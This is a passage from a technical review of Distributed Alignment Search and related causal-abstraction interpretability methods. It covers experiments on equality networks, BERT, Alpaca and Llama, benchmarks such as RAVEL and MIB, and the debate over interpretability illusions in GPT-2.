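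Gradient descent made the search feasible. On the equality task, DAS took 502 seconds. Testing 32 groups of neurons took 31 seconds, and at that rate testing all 600 million groups of 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken about 19 years. The size of R still limits the method. A full rotation of a 512-number vector has about 262,000 entries, and a rotation that mixed the vectors of all the tokens in a BERT input would have about 15.4 billion. Geiger and colleagues point out that the experimenter needs only the rows for the chosen subspace, or 1,024 entries for two directions in a 512-number vector.

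With DAS, the experimenter still has to choose the number of directions by hand. Laird (2024) explains in *Distributed Alignment Search* that this means repeating the search for each candidate number and each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions along with the rotation. Both versions are still used, for example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies them to how language models handle pronouns.

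### Hierarchical equality

The first experiment used networks that had learned hierarchical equality from 1.92 million examples. Each object was a random vector, and the networks had three layers of either 16 or 32 neurons. They answered every test question correctly, including those about vectors that had not appeared in training.

Geiger and colleagues compared three algorithms that solve the task. The first computes both comparisons and then checks whether they agree. The second has a variable for the left comparison only and does the rest in a single step. The third stores the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. They also ran two baselines that swapped whole neurons. One was a brute-force search that tried windows of neighbouring neurons and kept the best. The other rounded the learned rotation to the nearest one-to-one matching between directions and neurons.

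| Hypothesis and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons, DAS | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Left comparison only, DAS | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| First object, DAS | 52% | 55% | 52% |
| Both comparisons, brute-force search | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Both comparisons, nearest neuron-aligned map | 73% | 56% | 48% |

The DAS figures are the highest IIA across all network widths and subspace sizes tested. Half the labels were true and half false, so a subspace with no useful content would score about 50 per cent.

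An experimenter using only neuron-based methods would have concluded that the algorithm with both comparisons described the network poorly. But the algorithm describes the first layer exactly when the coordinates are rotated. The hypothesis about the first object never did much better than chance, so the method does not fit just any algorithm that gives the right answers.

By the third layer, the score for both comparisons is close to chance, as expected if the network has already combined them. If the layer held only the final answer, a swap would carry over the source's answer, which matches the algorithm's prediction half the time.

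These scores come from the same pairs that trained R, and each is the best of three runs, so they could overstate how well the method works. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with ten runs and scored them on 10,000 interventions that were not used to train R. With linear maps, they also found that the two equality hypotheses scored much lower in the third layer and that the first-object hypothesis stayed at about 50 per cent throughout. The standard description of the method now includes scoring on new interventions, as in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

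The perfect score also depended on the size of the subspaces. In the 16-neuron network, one direction for each comparison gave an IIA of 88 per cent, two gave 97, and eight gave 100. Eight directions for each of the two variables take up the entire layer. The result with two directions is in some ways more impressive, because it leaves twelve of the sixteen directions untouched. In principle, one direction is enough for a true-or-false variable, and Li and colleagues limited DAS to one when they searched GPT-2 for such variables.

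### Entailment in BERT

In the second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on MoNLI, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation. "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments", although a sitar is an instrument. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. If they do, the algorithm reverses the result of the word comparison. BERT labelled every training and test example correctly.

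DAS searched only the vector above a special marker at the start of the input, in layers 7, 9 and 11. BERT makes its final classification from the vector at this position, which has 768 numbers. At layer 9, with 256 directions for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent for the full algorithm. The best score was 67 per cent at layer 7 and 92 per cent at layer 11. Rounding the learned rotation to individual neurons lowered the score to 51 per cent, so swapping neurons would have revealed no sign of the algorithm.

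An algorithm with only the entailment variable also scored 100 per cent at layer 9, even with 64 directions. This is compatible with the first result, since a network that computes both variables also computes each one. But an algorithm whose variable was the identity of one of the two words scored up to 96 per cent at the same layer, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that BERT represents entailment. In the equality network, the corresponding hypothesis had scored no better than guessing.

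### What else the subspace contains

A perfect IIA shows that the subspace carries enough to determine the variable, but not that it carries nothing else. In the equality network Sutter and colleagues used, each object is a vector of four numbers, so a subspace with eight directions has room for both objects of the left pair, not just the result of comparing them. If it held the objects, a swap would bring in the source's pair, later layers would compare the two objects, and the output would always match the algorithm's prediction. Similarly, 256 directions of a BERT vector could hold two words, and replacing both words would also replace the relation between them.

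To tell these cases apart, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace it had found. The second subspace had half as many directions, and its training labels came from the algorithm whose variable is the identity of a single input. Suppose the base contains the words "car" and "vehicle", so that the first entails the second, and the source supplies "taxi" as the new second word. If the subspace encodes both words, intervening on some part of it can replace "vehicle" with "taxi" and leave "car" in place. The answer should then change, because a car need not be a taxi. If the subspace encodes only whether one word entails the other, intervening on part of it can't make this replacement.

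The second search scored 50 to 51 per cent in the equality network, which is chance, and 97 to 98 per cent in BERT. The BERT subspace that had seemed to encode a variable for entailment contained a "data structure", in the paper's phrase, holding the identities of two words. The entailment algorithm still passes its own test because the two words determine the relation between them. But it describes the contents of the subspace too coarsely, and an IIA of 100 per cent did not reveal this.

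The difference affects how one would expect BERT to perform on new material. A network with a general representation of entailment has separated the relation from the words, whereas one that keeps the words must work out the relation afterwards, perhaps from what it has learned about particular pairs. In a lecture recorded at Stanford (2023), one of the developers of DAS called BERT's solution "brittle" for this reason. The suspicion is reasonable, but the swaps do not test it, and BERT made no mistakes on the held-out examples.

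A low IIA is weaker evidence than a high one, so the negative result for the equality network needs more care than the positive one for BERT. A search can fail because the directions do not exist or because gradient descent missed them. In BERT, a search of the whole layer 9 vector for 128 directions that carry a word's identity reached 93 per cent, but a search for 128 such directions inside the 256-direction entailment subspace reached 98 per cent. The first search missed these better directions even though they were available to it. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the starting point, so they report the best of several runs. Still, the equality subspaces are small enough to search easily, and Sutter and colleagues' ten runs over the whole layer also scored at chance on the first-object hypothesis.

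Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network's equality variables are "entirely abstracted" from the objects. Sutter and colleagues' measurements do not quite support this claim. They ran 1.28 million inputs through their own copy of the network and found no two with the same hidden vector, so each vector still determines which objects went in. The network pushes the vectors for inputs with the same comparison results close together. The smallest distance between two inputs with the same results was about half the smallest distance between two with different results. For the hidden vectors in the first layer, this ratio was about a twentieth. The objects' identities remain as small differences between nearly identical vectors, and nobody has found a linear subspace that lets an experimenter swap them.

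### A network that has learned nothing

DAS trains R to produce the predicted answers, so it might succeed by exploiting accidental properties of the network instead of finding a variable that the network uses. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights. These networks performed at chance on the equality task (50% correct), so there was no algorithm for DAS to find. All of them took 16 numbers as input, but they had different numbers of hidden neurons.

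DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Each neuron in a random network computes an arbitrary function of the input. A handful of neurons are unlikely to track whether two objects are equal, but among thousands there will be combinations that happen to do so, at least roughly. If moving along such a combination also happens to affect the output in the right way, gradient descent can find it. R also grows with the width of the layer, which gives the search far more freedom to fit the examples. Specifying half the directions takes 128 numbers (8 × 16) in a 16-neuron layer and 1.28 million (800 × 1,600) in a 1,600-neuron layer.

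Geiger and colleagues take the result as evidence that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That is a fair reading for the 16- and 32-neuron networks in their equality experiment, where the perfect score is hard to dismiss. The result is weaker evidence for language models, whose hidden vectors have thousands of numbers. The conclusion also depends on R being linear, which assumes that variables lie along straight directions in representation space. With flexible non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80 per cent on a random network with only 16 neurons per layer. An IIA from a large model is therefore most informative when compared with the score that the same search achieves on a random network of the same width.

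## Finding and scoring variables in large language models

One run of DAS searches one location for a subspace of one size. In a three-layer network, an experimenter can repeat the search for every location and size. A language model with 32 layers and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers computes 2,560 of these vectors for an 80-token prompt, so trying every size at every location would take more than ten million searches. Researchers have therefore automated these choices one by one. They have also built benchmarks that compare the resulting subspaces with what simpler methods find.

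### Learning the size of the subspace

To learn the size of the subspace, the Boundless DAS method from *Interpretability at Scale* rotates the whole hidden vector, numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d, and assigns variable j the coordinates between two boundaries, b(j) and b(j+1). Gradient descent cannot adjust a sharp boundary, because a tiny shift usually leaves the same coordinates inside it. Boundless DAS uses a soft mask instead:

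mask(k) = σ((k − b(j))/β) × σ((b(j+1) − k)/β)

Here k is the number of the coordinate, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a temperature that controls how blurred the edges are. For a single variable, the intervention mixes the two runs coordinate by coordinate:

edited(k) = (1 − mask(k)) × base(k) + mask(k) × source(k)

Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 100 and β is 10. Coordinate 50 then takes 99 per cent of its value from the source, while coordinate 110, just outside the boundary, takes 27 per cent. Moving the boundary slightly changes these shares, and therefore the loss, slightly, so gradient descent can improve its position. Training gradually lowers β, and when it reaches 1, coordinate 110 takes less than 0.01 per cent of its value from the source. After training, the experimenter rounds the mask to zeros and ones, which turns the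 edit into an ordinary distributed interchange intervention.

### How Alpaca checks a price

Researchers first applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a price and a range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and Alpaca had to answer yes only if the price fell within the range. It answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

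*Interpretability at Scale* compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary:** one true-or-false variable records whether the price is above the lower limit.
- **Left and right boundary:** a second variable also records whether the price is below the upper limit.
- **Midpoint distance:** the algorithm computes the middle of the price range and checks how far the price is from it. The variable is the midpoint.
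- **Bracket identity:** a single variable stores both limits.

A swap can distinguish the two-boundary algorithm from the midpoint and bracket algorithms. Suppose the range is 1.30 to 8.55 in both prompts, the base price is 0.50 and the source price is 9.50. The answer to both prompts is no. If the base run takes its lower-limit variable from the source, the two-boundary algorithm predicts yes, because 9.50 is above the lower limit and 0.50 is below the upper one. The midpoint and bracket algorithms predict no change, because both prompts have the same range.

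The researchers searched seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The highest IIA was 90 per cent for the left boundary and 86 per cent for both boundaries. A random rotation would score about 50 per cent for either. IIA reached 70 per cent for the midpoint and 72 per cent for the bracket, against a baseline of about 60 per cent. An IIA of 90 per cent can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because some swaps move the model out of a state that would have led to a mistake.

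The boundary variables appeared around layer 10, a token or so after the price, and again in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Scores dropped sharply at the tokens in between, which suggests that Alpaca finishes its comparisons soon after processing the price and later copies the results to the position where it answers. Each variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the vector.

These figures are the best of many locations and three runs each, so the transfer tests are more persuasive. The researchers trained a rotation on the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then applied it unchanged to the range 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 94 per cent on the first range and 95 on the second. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction left the two-boundary IIA at 83 per cent, and so did asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With the new answer words, the alignment failed only in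 the last few layers at the final token, where the model seems to combine the result with the word it is about to produce.

The same search, run on a LLaMA model with random weights, reached an IIA of 69 per cent at some locations, about as good as always giving the most common answer (66 per cent). It could also make the random model favour the words "dog" and "give", but the score fell to zero on every transfer test. Alpaca's boundary variables are therefore not just an accident of searching a large vector space, although the tests do not show whether the swaps put the model into internal states that no ordinary prompt would produce.

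### Changing one attribute without the others

The BERT experiment showed that a successful swap can carry more than the intended variable. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to detect this. It covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, including a city's country and a laureate's year of birth.

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for "continent". The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the part of the "Paris" vector in that subspace with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute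 unchanged. The Disentangle score is their average.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which part of a hidden representation to swap in Llama-2-7B, always at the last token of the entity's name. One method used principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Another used a sparse autoencoder, which broke each vector of 4,096 numbers into a few active features out of 16,384. The autoencoder learned these features without concept labels, so the researchers used a classifier to pick those that predict an attribute.

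| What the researchers swapped | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, so it isn't penalised for including directions that also affect other attributes. In Llama-2, the subspace it found for any attribute of a city also tended to change the city's continent and time zone. Multi-task DAS adds a loss term that penalises changes to the other attributes. This produced a gain of eight points on new prompts, which suggests that much of the overlap came from how DAS searches for subspaces rather than from the model.

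No method could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, and all five methods that trained on labelled data had trouble with the same pairs. The benchmark requires a city's language to stay the same when its country is changed, which is odd. If Paris were in Japan, its language would probably be Japanese, so a model that changes both may be organising its knowledge sensibly. A score below 100 can therefore reflect either a poor method or a real connection in the model.

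### A second network that chooses the location

Multi-task DAS still needs a person to choose the token, and the last token of a name is only a convention. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to make the choice. For each swap, it works as follows:

1. It reads a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and draws on the target model's hidden vectors for both prompts.
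2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving each base token alone.
3. It computes a vector v from the description and uses it to reflect a fixed set of directions into a new set. The reflection, I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), preserves lengths and angles, so the directions remain orthonormal.
4. It swaps the resulting subspace between the chosen tokens.

With HyperDAS, the experimenter still chooses the layer. On RAVEL, with Llama-3-8B as the target, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 when each entity type had its own hypernetwork and 80.7 when all five types shared one. Multi-task DAS averaged 76.0. For each pass through the training data for one attribute, HyperDAS used about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS.

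A network this flexible can score well without locating anything. The target model's vectors reveal which attribute the base prompt is asking about, so the hypernetwork could learn to make an effective swap when that attribute matches the description and do nothing otherwise. It would then score perfectly on both halves of the benchmark. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the relevant part of the base prompt. They also found that, during training, the hypernetwork could blend vectors from many tokens into one replacement. These blends could score about 94 per cent, but they failed completely once each source token had to match a single base token, as the final evaluation requires.

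For three-token city names, the hypernetwork usually read the value from the last token and wrote it to the second-last. This fits poorly with the idea that the model stores an attribute in a single location, because the hypernetwork should then select the same token for both. Sun and colleagues trained another version that treats the two prompts alike. It did about as well on cities (84 against 82), but the score on verbs fell from 96 to 63. For verbs, at least, the high score seems to depend on writing the value to a different place from where it was read.

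### A wider comparison

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to more tasks and models. It has one track for finding circuits, meaning the components and connections that matter for a task, and another for finding the variables of an algorithm. The second track uses five tasks: two kinds of multiple-choice question, two-digit addition, choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John, and part of RAVEL. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model is tested on every task.

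The simpler multiple-choice task states a fact, such as that a box is brown, and asks for the letter of the matching colour. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, Mueller and colleagues used source prompts with different letters and a different correct position. Swapping in the source's position should make the model output the letter at that position in the base prompt, while swapping in the source's letter should make it output that letter.

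For neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features, the researchers trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B at its best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets.

| What the researchers swapped | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | Country of a city | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
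| DAS subspace | 91 (77) | 84 (74) | 64 (58) | 65 (54) |
| Selected neurons | 73 (66) | 82 (69) | 59 (53) | 58 (47) |
| Selected principal components | 74 (53) | 83 (72) | 54 (48) | 56 (37) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 65 (58) | 67 (55) | 57 (50) | 55 (38) |
| Whole vector | 68 (46) | 72 (47) | 53 (47) | 45 (35) |

DAS did best in nearly every comparison, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions for the specific variable being tested. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons, and often worse, even though researchers train autoencoders to find more meaningful units. The autoencoders were public ones trained for general use. They might still be valuable for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for, an ability MIB does not measure.

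Some variables are too easy or too hard to show which method is better. For the letter of the answer in the simple questions, swapping the whole vector and DAS both scored 100 per cent at the best layer of Llama. The carried digit in addition was too hard. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1. Replacing that 1 with the carried digit from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method reliably produced such changes in Llama, and results for Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

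MIB has a public leaderboard, and a competition in 2025 brought new entries. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team entered the track for variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a non-linear function during training, and the other also adds a small neural network. On Llama, both raised the best score for a city's country from 64 to nearly 80, and the score for its continent from 83 to 89. The simpler extension scored 65 on the carried digit, the same as DAS.

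Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The two extensions scored about equally on RAVEL, so the extra network contributed little there. But the leaderboard measures only how often swaps succeed, and the entries didn't include controls such as the random-weight model in the Alpaca study.

### Matching effects instead of training

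Finding the right layer is often the part of a search that takes the most computation. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) searches for it without gradient descent. It swaps each variable of the algorithm over many pairs of inputs and records how the output changes, then does the same for each candidate site in the network, such as a layer or a group of neurons. A variable and the site that carries it should affect the output in similar ways.

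PLOT matches the two sets of records by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. The distance between a variable and a site is the squared distance between their records. This produces a table of weights that shows how strongly each variable corresponds to each site, and a variant of the method allows irrelevant sites to receive almost no weight. PLOT then tests the most promising sites on separate data. It can repeat the process on a finer scale, first choosing a layer and then directions within it.

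On the hierarchical equality task, PLOT reached an average IIA of 99.3 per cent in 4 seconds, while DAS reached 99.7 per cent in 184 seconds, including its search over layers and subspace sizes. PLOT edited individual neurons, an approach that had seemed hopeless in the original DAS experiments on a similar network. But its edits are more flexible than plain swaps. They can combine neurons from all three layers, and they multiply the difference between source and base by an adjustable strength, so an edited neuron may overshoot its source value.

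The time savings matter more in a language model. Chang and colleagues compared methods on Gemma-2-2B, using MIB's simple multiple-choice questions. A full DAS search through the model's 26 layers took about eight and a half hours and averaged 89.6 per cent accuracy over the position and letter variables. Using DAS to search only the layers chosen by PLOT took 25 minutes and averaged 87.5 per cent. PLOT alone, using principal components, took 68 minutes and averaged 86.1 per cent. Training a mask over principal components was almost as accurate (85.7 per cent) and took only 15 minutes, so PLOT is more useful as a guide for DAS than as a replacement for it.

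### How Llama adds six months to August

MIB's failure to find a carried digit may simply mean that Llama adds in another way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than starting at August and moving six steps round a circle of months. The circular method was an obvious guess because earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle in representation space, and that small transformers trained on modular arithmetic compute with circles.

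The researchers used DAS to look for three variables at the last token of the prompt: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked almost every time. Just after that MLP, the starting month's IIA was about 80 points lower, and the answer's IIA was 100 per cent. Separately trained searches for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition gave nearly the same pattern at the same layer. However, a circle of answers did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

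This suggests a shared mechanism, but the same layer could contain two different mechanisms. To test this, Feucht and colleagues swapped representations between tasks. When they copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". These swaps succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as Llama answers correctly without intervention.

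The reverse swap is stronger evidence. The researchers copied the subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and the model answered 14. Over 60 per cent of such swaps gave the predicted sum, if one also counts an odd error in which Llama adds a further 100 and answers 114. If Llama had already reduced the sum to a month, swaps for 3 and 15 would have given the same answer, since both mean March, but they gave different numbers. The swaps also explain some of Llama's mistakes. For example, it often gives the wrong month for twenty months after October, where the correct sum is 30. On questions Llama had answered incorrectly, 63 per cent of swaps still gave the correct sum, so in those cases it had done the addition but failed to convert the result to a month.

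To see how layer 18 computes the sum, Feucht and colleagues looked for Fourier features, which represent a number as positions on several circles. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the circle gives the last digit. On a circle of period 2, the position shows whether a number is odd or even. Llama's features had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, even for months, whose natural period is 12. The researchers located these features with probes trained only on addition. When they changed the features in questions about months, weekdays and hours, the answers shifted to match the new sum. They had to scale the features to ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the representation also contribute.

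In that MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, do most of the addition. They fall into groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle of one period. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 handle odd and even sums. When the researchers turned off only those two, some of the probability of the right answer moved to the numbers on either side of it.

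Each of these circles gives the position of the whole sum directly, so none needs a separate carried digit. That fits MIB's result for the same model, though Feucht and colleagues did not test for a carry. Their account covers one model and one kind of question, and leaves out the last step, in which Llama turns 14 into February.

### Scoring explanations when the answer is known

Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a language model uses, so a benchmark like MIB can rank methods but can't show whether a high score means the explanation is right. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested the scores themselves. They assembled ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas of moving particles, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor, and a transformer whose weights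 a compiler generated from a known program. For each system, they wrote the correct mapping between the detailed system and its explanation, and made versions in which the explanation was wrong.

A comparison of more than thirty measures found that those based on predicting outputs, or on reading information out of internal states, did not reliably separate right explanations from wrong ones. Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall, but in six further experiments, each with one planted flaw, IIA detected only two of the flaws.

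IIA compares only final outputs, so an explanation can be wrong about the steps in between and still pass. IIA also doesn't intervene on parts of the system that the explanation omits, even if they affect the result. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called causal abstraction error (CAE), which can intervene on several variables at once and also adds random disturbances to the omitted parts. These disturbances should not change the result if the omitted parts are irrelevant. CAE detected all six flaws tested, but missed two of them when the disturbances were left out.

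The number of trials needed depends mainly on how rare the error is. Thirty interventions were enough to expose most of the wrong explanations. But if an explanation fails on one input in a hundred, about 300 random trials are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, whatever the size of the network. Each of MIB's test sets for simple multiple choice has 50 questions, so it could easily miss such an error.

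CAE would be harder to apply to a language model than to these simulations. Most of a hidden vector lies outside the subspace for any one variable, and random noise there could make the model's answers worse even if the explanation were correct. Causal scrubbing reduces this problem by filling the parts the explanation omits with values from real inputs. Méloux and colleagues also point out that CAE tests only the mapping supplied to it, so a complicated enough mapping may still pass.

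## When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

A high IIA shows that a network gives the predicted answers after a swap, but not how the swap produced them. A swap can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and later layers may respond to that state through a route they never use in normal processing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this happens and calls it an interpretability illusion.

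### A network that copies its input

Their smallest example takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers and an output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h3. The first hidden number, h1, varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call h2 dormant because it is zero for every input, although changing it would change the output.

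Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a swap can have these results:

| What the experimenter swaps | Edited vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The halfway direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base's coordinate along it is 0.71 and the source's is 3.54, and the difference of 2.83 comes entirely from h1. But the swap adds (2, 2, 0), which is 2.83 times the direction, so it raises h2 as well. The output doubles h2's new value of 2 and adds the base's own 1, giving 5. An experimenter who looked only at outputs would measure an IIA of 100 per cent and conclude that this direction carries x.

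DAS can make this error because its training objective favors any direction that produces the predicted output. An equal mixture of the two directions changes the activation most along the dormant one, so gradient descent should find roughly that mixture.

Comparing the swap with a larger one can expose the problem. Suppose h1 and h2 belong to an MLP in a transformer, while h3 is in the residual stream, which carries information past the MLP. Swapping the entire MLP gives h1 = 5 and h2 = 0, and the output stays at 1. Swapping only the halfway direction changes the output to 5, so this part of the MLP appears to have an effect that the MLP as a whole lacks.

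### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task of ending a sentence about Mary and John with the name that has appeared only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

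That MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, which corresponds to h1.

The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in that order, using names and sentence templates absent from training. They mainly measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. Without a swap, the gap averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 100 per cent fall in the gap makes the two names equally likely, and a negative percentage means the gap grew.

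| What the researchers swapped | Fall in the score gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the direction in the MLP halved the gap, although swapping the whole MLP did not reduce it at all. Most of the effect vanished without the direction's null-space part, which cannot influence the output. For the direction in the stream, removing the null-space part made little difference. (Every direction in the stream can affect some later layer, so the null space here consists of the directions that have no effect on three of the name-copying heads.) The stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the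 direction that most affects those heads' choice between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

When swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole component, that is a warning sign but not proof that the intervention succeeded for the wrong reason. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than swapping the whole stream, 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent.

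Two further tests strengthen the case against the MLP direction. In the first, the problem remained with larger subspaces. With 100 directions in the MLP, the gap fell by 62 per cent, but by only 17 per cent once the researchers separated the null-space parts from the rest. In the second, they ran DAS on an untrained MLP with random weights and added the change that the swap caused in its output to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one.

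Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in nearly every MLP that lies between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP receives the signal as part of its input, so its hidden numbers vary with the signal, including within the null space. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, so some combination of hidden numbers will reproduce the signal. DAS only has to combine the two into one direction. The researchers therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the swap, and checking the result by means other than the final output. The BERT and Alpaca searches described earlier used residual stream vectors, so this error is less likely there.

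### Swapping facts and editing them

A second experiment used factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in an MLP's activations at the last token of the subject. Swapping the activations' components along this direction between the two prompts often made the model give the other fact's answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space component or swapped the MLP's full activations.

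These swaps closely resemble the edits made by ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix, abᵀ, to an MLP's output matrix W. For a hidden vector x, this changes the layer's output by (b·x)a, a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on x. Swapping along a direction v, from a source vector s into a base vector u, changes the output by (v·s − v·u)Wv, which is also a fixed vector multiplied by a number. A rank-one edit can therefore match any such swap if a is (v·s − v·u)Wv and b is any vector for which b·u = 1. The edit applies at every token, while the swap applies at only one, but in practice the edit changed the model's answers in almost the same way.

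The correspondence also holds approximately in reverse. In layers 20 to 35, the researchers could imitate ROME's edits well by removing a hidden vector's component along a single direction whose length was left free. Without the null-space part, the imitation produced less than a thousandth of the possible gain in the new answer's probability.

This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at almost any layer, regardless of where causal tracing locates the fact. An edit can activate a dormant direction in an MLP that never stored the fact. That is acceptable in editing, where the aim is to change the model, but the edit's success is then no evidence about where the fact was stored.

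### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them developed. They accept that swaps can work as described, but reject the label "illusion".

Wu and colleagues' central argument is geometric. The inputs determine the directions along which hidden vectors vary, and the next layer's weights determine its null space, the directions that layer ignores. These two sets of directions need not be perpendicular, so a direction that the network really uses will usually have some component in the null space, and a swap may well have a weaker effect without that component. The same is true of swaps of whole neurons. They conclude that these cases reflect real properties of distributed representations, which a good method ought to reveal.

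They apply the null-space test to the copying network's h3, which both sides consider the correct direction. The vector (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the correct direction.

The drop in this counterexample occurs only because the remainder has a length of 0.45, whereas a swap normally uses a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder, and they say that this makes the drop larger, but rescaling removes the drop and gives an output of 5. The halfway direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on a single direction and both remainders point along it. The copying network is therefore too simple for the test to separate a good direction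 from a bad one, and it cannot show whether the test misleads in GPT-2. The geometric argument that a null-space part is not in itself a sign of error still holds, because it does not depend on the example.

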